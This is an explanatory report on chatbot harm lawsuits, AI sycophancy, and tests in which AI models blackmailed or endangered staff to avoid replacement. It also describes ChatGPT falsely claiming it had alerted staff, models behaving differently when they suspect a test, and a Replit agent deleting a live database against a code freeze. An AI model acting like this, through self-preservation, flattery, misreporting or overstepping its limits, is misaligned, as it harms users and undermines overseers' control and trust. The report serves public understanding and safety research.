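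OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended.

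OpenAI had some warning from a few expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, people who tried the update liked it, and the company had no test aimed specifically at sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the trial had also found that users of the new version were more likely to come back every day.

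Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the update, so the update can't explain his death. His parents' case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's post is therefore good evidence of how sycophancy can arise in training, but it doesn't show that the company accepts blame for his death.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, directed Jonathan to cause a "catastrophic accident" close to Miami's main airport and to leave no witnesses or records behind (O'Brien, 2026). Jonathan did not carry out the mission, and killed himself after what his father describes as escalating delusions.

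Google replied that Gemini had made clear to him that it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Google's statement and the father's allegation could both be true, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and continue a delusional story in the next.

In May Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) summarises Google's argument that the complaint is framed around the chatbot's design but is really about its output, and that product liability law, which courts developed for physical goods, doesn't apply to ideas and their expression.

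### Where the lawsuits stand

Most of the known ChatGPT cases are in California. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February court order, lists the Raines' case among those considered for coordination, in which one judge handles the early stages of similar lawsuits together. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of eight cases described in the motion that led to the order concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, although public debate has concentrated on children.

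The group had grown to about two dozen lawsuits by July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December it had reached 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

A central question before the San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a defect in the product caused harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside those rules. The families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove carelessness.

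Some cases involve harm to people who never used the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself. A federal judge has let a related case continue alongside the one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge ruled only on whether the two cases could run in parallel.

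Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse the company of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. On that claim, a state may not need to prove what caused any particular death, which would make its case easier to prove than a family's.

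### Chatbots as dangerous products

Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group that represents several of the families, argues that OpenAI designed its models to exploit people's vulnerabilities and keep them talking. Its director, Meetali Jain, accuses the company of "treating the general public like guinea pigs". The group describes a user's death in another of its cases as one of the "foreseeable consequences of deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale". On this view, the cause is a business strategy of releasing powerful products and learning from what happens, and the company is to blame.

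Human-like design is a large part of the complaint. Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, had raised this concern before any of these lawsuits. In 2023, after a Belgian man died following weeks of conversation with a chatbot, she repeated the paper's warning that people read meaning into a language model's output. "To throw something like that into sensitive situations is to take unknown risks," she told the news site Motherboard. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at DAIR, call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". If they are right, a company that gives a chatbot a warm voice and has it call itself "I" encourages a mistake people already tend to make.

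Other design choices can deepen the attachment. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The AI Now Institute is concerned with the power behind such choices. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that we should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

Children have less experience with which to judge a confident reply. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that the chatbot led his son to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. In a second case against Google, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl allege that she came across Gemini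 by chance in the search engine on her school laptop and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) also alleges that Google's executives knew the model was their most dangerous yet and released it anyway to catch up with competitors.

Product liability law fits this account of the problem. A family can sue without establishing what a language model understands or waiting for a legislature to create a regulator. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which might show outsiders what its staff knew before a release. After the court let Garcia's claims go forward, Jain and the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of technology companies, welcomed the decision in a joint statement, *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. But this remedy comes only after someone has been hurt, and a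 company can settle before the most revealing documents become public.

The ethics account explains less about how the failures happened. A decision to make a chatbot warm doesn't explain why it refers a user to a crisis line in one message and ignores the crisis in another, or why safeguards that work in a short exchange fail in a long one. OpenAI gained nothing commercially when its safety training degraded. A full explanation also has to include how little control developers have over what a model learns.

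### Chatbots as a warning about control

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took up Raine's death in an interview with the *Guardian* in September 2025. He was about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His argument has four steps:

1. AI companies try to train their models to be helpful and harmless.
2. A model talked to a teenager in a way that drove him towards suicide, which its creators neither wanted nor intended.
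3. So training produced something other than what the developers were aiming for.
4. If developers can't reliably produce the behaviour they want now, the same gap could be catastrophic in a system much more intelligent than people.

Soares wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. In Entman's terms, he defines the problem as a loss of control and the cause as a training method that nobody fully understands. He blames the whole industry for continuing to use it. He sees Raine's death as both a tragedy and a warning of worse to come.

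The argument highlights the fact that no OpenAI employee wrote the messages Raine received or approved them in advance, which the lawsuits can obscure. When an ordinary product is defective, such as a car with bad brakes, engineers can usually trace the failure to a part. OpenAI's engineers could identify the reward that had made GPT-4o too flattering, but only after the public had seen the result.

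The second step needs more care. The Raines claim that OpenAI wanted users to form an attachment to ChatGPT and neglected the dangers, not that it wanted their son to die. If they are right, training may have achieved much of what the company wanted, and the death resulted from pursuing that aim recklessly. This case would then give less support to Soares's third step, because much of the gap would be between the company's stated aims and its real ones.

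The fourth step is a prediction, which a chatbot's behaviour can illustrate but not establish. It would be more plausible if sycophancy persisted in more capable models despite serious efforts to remove it, and less plausible if developers could reliably remove it when they tried. Tests on LessWrong and elsewhere offer some early evidence.

### Studies of AI-linked delusion

In August 2025 the researcher Tim Hua published *AI Induced Psychosis: A shallow investigation* on LessWrong. He tested a range of chatbots by having xAI's Grok 4 play nine users whose delusions grew more severe as the conversation went on. One user starts out curious about prime numbers, comes to believe in a new mathematical framework and leaves a job to pursue it. Grok 4 then graded the chatbots' replies on whether they encouraged the delusion and how well they followed therapeutic practice.

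DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did worst by a wide margin. OpenAI's GPT-5 did noticeably better than GPT-4o, supporting the user while disagreeing somewhat. Hua recommended that developers test their models in long conversations, hire psychiatrists and use the guidance in therapy manuals.

His results fit the ethics reading at least as well as Soares's. If models of broadly similar ability differ this much, developers' choices matter a great deal, and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI could reduce the problem when it tried. But Grok 4 may play a person with psychosis badly, and it may share blind spots with the models it grades. No real users took part, so the tests can't show how the chatbots' replies affect people.

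Another LessWrong writer, Adele Lopez, studied real users by reading their public posts. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) describes people, many on Reddit, who believed they had awakened a conscious persona in a chatbot. They published manifestos on the persona's behalf and shared prompts that would bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez dated the surge in such cases to around April 2025 and compared the personas to parasites because they seemed to spread through their users. A more ordinary explanation is that people with similar interests found each other and copied each other's prompts. The posts also can't be used to estimate how common the experience is, because they come only from people who chose to publish them.

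The most detailed evidence comes from Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in 2025 believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He is now suing OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained Brooks's transcript of about a million words and used software to classify a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages. The software classed more than 85 percent as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90 percent as affirming that Brooks was special. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT told him it had alerted OpenAI's staff, though it had no means of doing so.

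OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed that software and published it in March 2025, so Adler found the warning signs with tools that OpenAI already had. The false claim about alerting staff also gives the catastrophic-risk community reason to worry, because a user relied on the system's own account of whether anyone was supervising it.

### "Unintended" and "foreseeable"

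Soares emphasises that developers didn't intend the harm, while the families' lawyers emphasise that it was foreseeable and profitable. These claims are compatible. Negligence law deals largely with people who cause harm they didn't want but should have expected, such as a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child.

Some of the best evidence of foreseeability comes from safety researchers, so OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted sycophancy or manipulation by its models. About 18 months before OpenAI gave more weight to human ratings, Sharma and colleagues described how such ratings encourage sycophancy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win the approval of simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2 percent of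 users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A company that looked only at average results could miss this.

The evidence that sycophancy was profitable is more mixed. The reported rise in daily use during the trial of the GPT-4o update shows that a more flattering model could serve the company's interests. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later released GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. When users complained that GPT-5 lacked warmth, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI was able to correct the fault despite commercial pressure, but that pressure made the correction harder to maintain.

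The two readings differ on what would happen without commercial pressure. Many in AI ethics would expect most of the harm to disappear if companies stopped rewarding engagement, tested properly and kept chatbots away from children. Soares would expect even a careful developer with no shareholders to run into unintended behaviour, though not necessarily in this form. Mathias Habib died a year after OpenAI withdrew its update and eight months after it released GPT-5. If his family's account is accurate, OpenAI's fixes were inadequate, but the case doesn't show whether the company was unable to do better or unwilling to pay for it.

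Internal documents could help to distinguish these explanations. Evidence that staff measured users' dependence and managers chose to keep it would support the ethics reading, while evidence of a serious effort to reduce it that failed for reasons nobody understood would support the control reading. The families' lawsuits are one of the few ways to obtain such documents, so catastrophic-risk researchers have their own reasons to want the cases to reach trial.

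The two readings together explain the GPT-4o update better than either alone. A company competing for users had good commercial reasons to reward answers that people liked. Training on that reward then produced behaviour that nobody at the company had specified, and the company's tests were too narrow to catch it. Liability would give companies a reason to test more carefully, but they would still need a way to find failures that appear only with a few vulnerable people. A treaty against superintelligence could leave chatbots like the one Raine used on the market.

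### How many people are affected?

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. Earlier that month, Altman had said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the share can be converted into a rough number of people.

| Sign detected during a week | Share of weekly users | Number, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
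| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

Adding the rows could count some people more than once, because one person may show several of these signs. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would also overcount, since many of the same people will appear week after week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. If its software wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. It could also have missed people who expressed themselves indirectly.

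Even an exact count would not show whether chatbots cause suicidal crises. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at night. Some may get worse as a result and others may get help, but OpenAI's figure would be the same either way. In a US government survey for 2023, about 3.7 million adults, or 1.4 percent, reported having made a suicide plan in the past year. The survey and OpenAI's figure cover different populations and periods, but any service with 800 million weekly users would have many users in crisis even if it did no harm.

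An experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives slightly better evidence. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The number of lawsuits is more recent than OpenAI's estimate, but it depends on how many families suspected a chatbot, gained access to the messages and found a lawyer.

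### Child safety brings the two communities together

Deaths linked to chatbots have produced some of the clearest cooperation between people who worry about present harm and people who worry about catastrophe. By March 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, on protecting children from AI harms, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The institute has a strategic reason as well as a moral one, since messages about mental health move the public more than messages about extinction do. Ethics researchers who suspect that such groups care about children mainly to win support can't easily test that suspicion, but the work may protect children whatever the motive.

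The same newsletter covered the Gavalas lawsuit in one line, which mentioned the suicide but not the alleged mission near the airport. The omission is notable because a chatbot directing someone towards mass violence is closer to the center's usual concerns. But one line has little room for detail, so the omission is weak evidence of what the center considered important.

The two communities' concerns have begun to appear in the same court filings. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 complain about suicide, sycophancy and children's data, but also about "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research as evidence that the company only pretended to be safe. This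 seems to be OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling superhuman AI, which mattered most to the catastrophic-risk community. If so, the states are using a broken promise about future systems to support a consumer-protection claim about a current one.

The private cases have moved in a similar direction. A lawyer for the Raines told Arshad that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous product to win "the AI race". Radu Lelutiu, who works with Tech Justice Law on two of the newer cases, said in October 2026 that "the AI arms race must be stopped". A month later, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had made that demand in 2023, and critics in AI ethics had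 accused the institute of fearmongering.

The coalition's members may find it harder to agree on remedies. The states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of failing to check whether its users are children, but checking ages usually requires collecting more data. The lawyers for the 13-year-old girl complain that Google never alerted her school or her parents, which would have required monitoring what she wrote. Safety researchers tend to favour more monitoring of dangerous conversations, while many ethics researchers have long opposed surveillance, including that of children in schools.

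## Mid-2025: tests in which AI models chose blackmail

In May and June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models, acting as assistants at invented companies, threatened to expose a colleague's affair to avoid being replaced. Because the tests were simulations and harmed nobody, they count as a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definitions. Some writers read them as an early warning about systems that protect their own goals. Sceptics saw a staged story, told in human-like language, that also made Anthropic's product look powerful.

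### The May test

Anthropic first reported the behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about how the company tested the model before releasing it. The researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

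Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the old one's values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different. Anthropic noted that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers therefore designed the scenario so that the model's only options were blackmail or accepting the replacement.

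Anthropic found such extreme actions rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models, and saw no sign of them in ordinary use. The model also made almost no attempt to hide what it was doing. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of the model. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's results to that version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it says it largely corrected before release.

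### The June study

In June, Anthropic and outside collaborators published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the main scenario. The researchers gave each model a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. Company emails then showed that the firm was adopting a global outlook and was about to replace the model, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The emails also indicated that the other decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

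The researchers counted a run as blackmail only if another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the reply to be attempted blackmail and a text search found the right email addresses and threatening words. All 16 models chose blackmail in at least some runs. The table combines figures from VentureBeat, *Good Models, Bad Choices* and Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*.

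| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted test) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted test) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted test) |

These figures don't reliably show which company's model is safest. The Decoder reported that the 96 percent for Claude came from a text-only version of the test, and that the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models. The models might have ranked differently in another scenario.

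When the researchers also removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped. When they kept the threat but gave the replacement system the same goals as the model, models still resorted to blackmail, according to VentureBeat. In their written reasoning, some called self-preservation critical or doubted that the replacement's goals were the same.

To study a goal conflict without any threat, the researchers had an apparent competitor ask for confidential plans. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that every model leaked documents at least occasionally. The rates ranged from 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 percent for several others. Either a threat or a goal conflict was therefore enough to produce harmful behaviour.

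Direct prohibitions reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. VentureBeat reported that the rate fell from 96 to 37 percent when the instructions prohibited jeopardising human safety or using personal affairs as leverage. In a more far-fetched scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. According to Salib, the models cancelled it about 60 percent of the time on average.

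### The warning-shot reading

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that the results were a sign of "rogue AI". He expects that as AI systems get better at pursuing goals, they will by default use any strategy that might succeed, including criminal ones. His main evidence is that the misconduct almost vanished when there was no threat. He calls the models' actions purposeful "in the behaviorist sense", which doesn't require them to have real intentions or experiences.

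Salib also answered a common complaint about earlier tests, that researchers had told models to pursue a goal at all costs. The June instructions didn't specify how much weight to give the goal, and some versions assigned no goal. He accepted that many models would have tried persuasion first if the emails hadn't shown that it would fail. But this didn't reassure him much, because companies replace AI models all the time.

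Models are indeed replaced routinely, but the blackmail scenario also requires the model to find out about the plan to replace it, hold damaging information about the person behind the plan, have no milder option, and be able to send a message that nobody checks. Salib's argument gives developers a reason to worry about that combination, but it isn't evidence that the combination is common.

Geoffrey Hinton makes a more general version of the argument. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. If so, nobody needs to program a survival instinct, and removing one would be difficult. The June variations fit this argument where the model had a mission to protect, but less well where its successor would have pursued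 the same mission, since the goal no longer depended on the old model's survival.

Some people who took the danger seriously also blamed the companies. Fortune (2025) quoted the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who has written with Salib about legal rights for AI systems. Goldstein said that even Anthropic was "constantly trying to beat OpenAI and release the newest model". According to the article, this pace leaves little time for thorough testing, a complaint similar to that of the families suing OpenAI.

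### The staged-story reading

Quanta Magazine's essay deals mainly with two earlier tests of the same kind. In one, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, supplied the account and a false name, and operated the website themselves, though people often retell the episode as the model's own scheme. In the other, a chatbot copied itself to a new server after researchers had told it that nothing mattered except its goal. The essay likens chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever scene they are given and continue it.

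The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute disputes Hinton's premise. She told Quanta Magazine that if you ask a person for a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks people wrongly assume that intelligence leads to such behavior, and that fluent language makes the illusion convincing.

The essay also describes system cards as voluntary documents that make good advertising, since a frightening product sounds powerful. The same charge came up again in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic reported one of the worst scores for its own model, which might put off a customer looking for an email assistant, and it played down the danger in its May document. But a company can benefit from attention it didn't seek, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic published the test as advertising.

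Two complaints from the ethics side bear on this test, though neither was about it. Heidy Khlaaf told a reporter, in an article the AI Now Institute republished, that Anthropic had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on ordinary harm such as chatbot errors. A writer in Tech Policy Press opposed personhood rights for AI because treating software as a person makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. That clashes directly with Salib's suggestion that the law could impose duties on AI systems themselves, as it already does on corporations. If a court fined an email agent for blackmail, the company that had given it everyone's correspondence might escape blame.

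The two communities disagree much less about practical precautions. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers behind the June study, told VentureBeat that the most important step was to limit an agent's permissions and keep people supervising it. The team also recommended requiring human approval for irreversible actions and giving agents access only to the information they need. An ethics researcher could defend each of these measures on privacy grounds without believing that a model wants to survive.

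*Good Models, Bad Choices* treats the blackmail as a corner case and argues that the skill needed to elicit it is a sign that current safeguards work. That argument is reasonable for ordinary use but less convincing for agents with broad access, because they could encounter by chance the situation that the researchers had to construct.

### *Lessons from a Chimp*

The most detailed criticism came from twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government safety body. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compares research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

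Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language produced memorable anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. After he published this finding, funding for the research collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Many claims rest on anecdotes, and many studies lack a hypothesis or a proper control. Researchers have no clear theory of what distinguishes scheming from following instructions. They also describe models in language that implies beliefs and desires.

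The first two criticisms apply only partly to the blackmail study, which counted how often the behaviour occurred and included a version without a threat. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not every criticism fits every paper. The other two criticisms are stronger. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers admitted closing off other ways of reaching the goal and putting heavy pressure on the model. They also question the study's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", arguing that an actor who plays a gangster well may be nothing like one offstage.

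Salib's best evidence, the version without a threat, shows that the blackmail depended on the threat, but not why. A model protecting its goals would stop blackmailing once the threat was gone, but so would a model continuing a thriller, because removing the threat also removes the story's conflict.

A better control would keep the structure of the test but replace shutdown with a neutral topic. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as over shutting itself down, its wavering over shutdown is weak evidence of a drive to survive.

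They also answered several objections in advance:

- **AI improves quickly and chimpanzees don't.** They concede this, and accept that early publication of rough results is sometimes justified.
- **A model that can scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to.** They agree that there is a risk, but consider it a lesser one, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.
- **The stakes are so high that researchers should accept weaker evidence.** They reply that the importance of a danger shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of whether it exists.

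The last answer is right about what to believe, but it still allows companies to take precautions. A company can restrict an agent's access to private email before anyone has settled why the blackmail happened, and the restriction does little harm if the sceptics turn out to be correct.

### What the headlines kept and dropped

Anthropic described the May blackmail result in three paragraphs of a 120-page system card. In his blog post *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison called it one of the card's "most entertaining details" and was not surprised that it drew so much attention.

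Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is careful to say "ability", which is what a test of this kind can demonstrate, but the headline doesn't mention a test. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* includes the 84 percent figure in its headline but not the conditions that produced it. Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) includes "up to" and says in its headline that the models were under threat, but not that the scenario was simulated.

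The worst error was in Çelebi (2025), *Anthropic finds*, which reported that 96 percent of top AI models had chosen blackmail. The figure was the share of runs in which the models with the highest blackmail rates, among the 16 tested, chose it. Çelebi's sentence did mention "test environments".

Other coverage was better and included context that the headlines left out. A Fortune (2025) report the day after Claude Opus 4's release called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the model had no ethical options, which is the most important caveat for understanding the blackmail figure. Four days later, a Fortune (2025) column praised Anthropic's openness but raised the possibility that the backlash would discourage other companies from publishing similar results.

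Full articles could mislead as well. VentureBeat wrote that the models "deliberately chose harmful actions" and treated their written reasoning as a record of calculation. Salib himself warned that such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model. Much further down in the article, VentureBeat quoted Aengus Lynch, one of the study's researchers, as saying that permission barriers largely prevented current systems from taking such actions.

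### Anthropic's later explanation

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published an explanation that gives the sceptics some support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and concluded that the training had mostly failed to cover the situation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent uses. In an unfamiliar situation, the model reverted to patterns from the text it was first trained on. It continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and in many stories about AI, a machine turns against people.

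The researchers tested this in two ways. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when they gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. They also trained models on invented stories about AI systems that behave well, and misconduct fell even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's intended character reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

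If Anthropic's account of its own model is correct, the staged-story reading was at least partly right about the cause. The behaviour could still do harm, because a model that mistakes a real office for fiction can still send the email. Melanie Mitchell made the same point to Quanta Magazine, warning that systems with access to a bank account could cause catastrophe "even if they're just role-playing". The explanation matters more for the remedy, because a drive for self-preservation that arises from intelligence itself would probably get worse as models improve, whereas developers can try to fill a gap in training.

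Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, which only reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the blackmail test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. A good score on a well-known test may therefore mean only that the developer has corrected the model's behavior in that test.

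### From a test score to a rate in real use

The 2025 experiments showed that many leading models could resort to blackmail under the stated conditions without being told to. Anthropic measured how often models did so in the test situation, but not how often agents would encounter such a situation in use, so the results can't establish how often blackmail would happen in practice.

Suppose an email agent handles ten million tasks a day and resorts to blackmail in 84 percent of situations like the one in the May test. It will attempt blackmail about eight times a day if one task in a million creates such a situation, but about once every four months if one in a billion does. Both frequencies are hypothetical, and running the same scenario more times would not show which is closer to the truth.

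In June 2025 the researchers said they had not seen this behaviour in real deployments. A year later, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, but also new simulated failures in newer models, including hidden changes to other people's work and help with fraud. They describe these failures as "early warning signs" rather than real incidents. The new study is more cautious than the 2025 coverage. One of the study's researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, where *Lessons from a Chimp* was written.

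Lynch and colleagues explain that they were searching for failures, and that a model's low failure rate might only mean they hadn't found a scenario that would make it fail more often. They ran each scenario 20 times per model. By their statistical method, a model that behaved well all 20 times could still have a true failure rate of up to 16 percent in that scenario.

### Models that recognise tests

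A test is also less informative if the model recognises it as a test and changes its behaviour in response. The June 2025 study had already found signs of this. When researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs it judged to be real and in 6.5 percent of those it judged to be a test.

Salib inferred that models may behave worse in real use than in the laboratory. That is possible, but the runs may have differed in other ways. A model more absorbed in the story, for example, might be more likely both to call it real and to follow the plot through to blackmail. Asking the model whether the scenario was real may also have changed its behaviour. The overall blackmail rate must lie between 6.5 and 55.1 percent, well below the 96 percent in the main test. If the two versions were otherwise alike, the question reduced blackmail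 whichever answer the model gave.

Summerfield and colleagues doubted that researchers should say a model "knows" it is in a test. Models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, but that doesn't show they know they are being tested. A program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The distinction matters for claims about self-awareness, but test results can mislead evaluators even if a model only reacts to the signs of a test.

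By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had become a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. Researchers now have a benchmark for the problem, *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

However, models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the model that most often hid its misconduct also most often suspected a test. Whether it suspected one in a given run made little difference to its behaviour, although there were too few runs to be sure. This complicates both readings. The result may exaggerate the danger if the model was playing along with a scene it recognised as fiction, but a test would understate the danger if models behaved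 well because they recognised it.

Evaluators therefore also need evidence from outside staged tests. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening. Tests can also affect people outside the invented scenario. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of its own cyber tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, which led the institute to pause its riskiest tests.

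## July 2025 to 2026: failures of AI agents in real use

The blackmail tests couldn't show how often AI agents would misbehave outside a staged scenario. Between July 2025 and July 2026, four incidents caused real damage, and both communities argued about them. A coding agent deleted a company's live database, an email agent deleted a researcher's messages, another agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

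Catastrophic-risk writers emphasise that agents ignored instructions and were hard to stop, and they expect more capable agents to do worse things. AI ethics writers blame unreliable products and the people who deployed them without proper safeguards. They also object to the phrase "rogue AI", because it draws attention away from those people.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Replit sells a service in which customers describe the software they want and an AI agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent on a project when it deleted a live database that it could change directly. He had declared a code freeze, which means that nobody should alter anything. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), his directives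 also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

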